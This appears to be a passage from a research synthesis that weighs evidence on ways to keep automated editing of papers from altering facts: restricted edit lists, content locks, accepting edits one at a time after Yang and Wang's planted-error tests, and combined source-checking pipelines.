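The strongest evidence supports limiting where an edit can go. When software applies a list of edits, it cannot change paragraphs that are not on the list, and readers of the PatchWrite documents always preferred the limited edit. A software lock protects the items it counts with the same certainty. Neither result shows that the edited passage is accurate.

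The evidence for accepting edits one at a time comes mainly from Yang and Wang's tests with planted errors and their small audits. They did not run an unrestricted fluency pass on the same papers to compare how many claims each method preserved, or ask readers whether the accepted paragraphs were easier to read. In one accepted edit, "If we remove the residual assumption" became "Without the residual assumption", and the only other change was to the word order of the last sentence. Strict checks may protect the facts partly by allowing only small improvements.

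Combining the methods might work, but there is less evidence for it. A system could correct a report against its sources, polish it with an edit list and locked content, and then check each changed claim against its source again. The source-checking experiments here used summaries and answers to questions, and Yang and Wang compared rewrites only with the original papers. These results don't show how well the full sequence would work on a long report with citations. Placeholders are also a plausible safeguard, but they weren't tested here, since Yang and Wang let the reviser work on the normal text and checked it afterwards.
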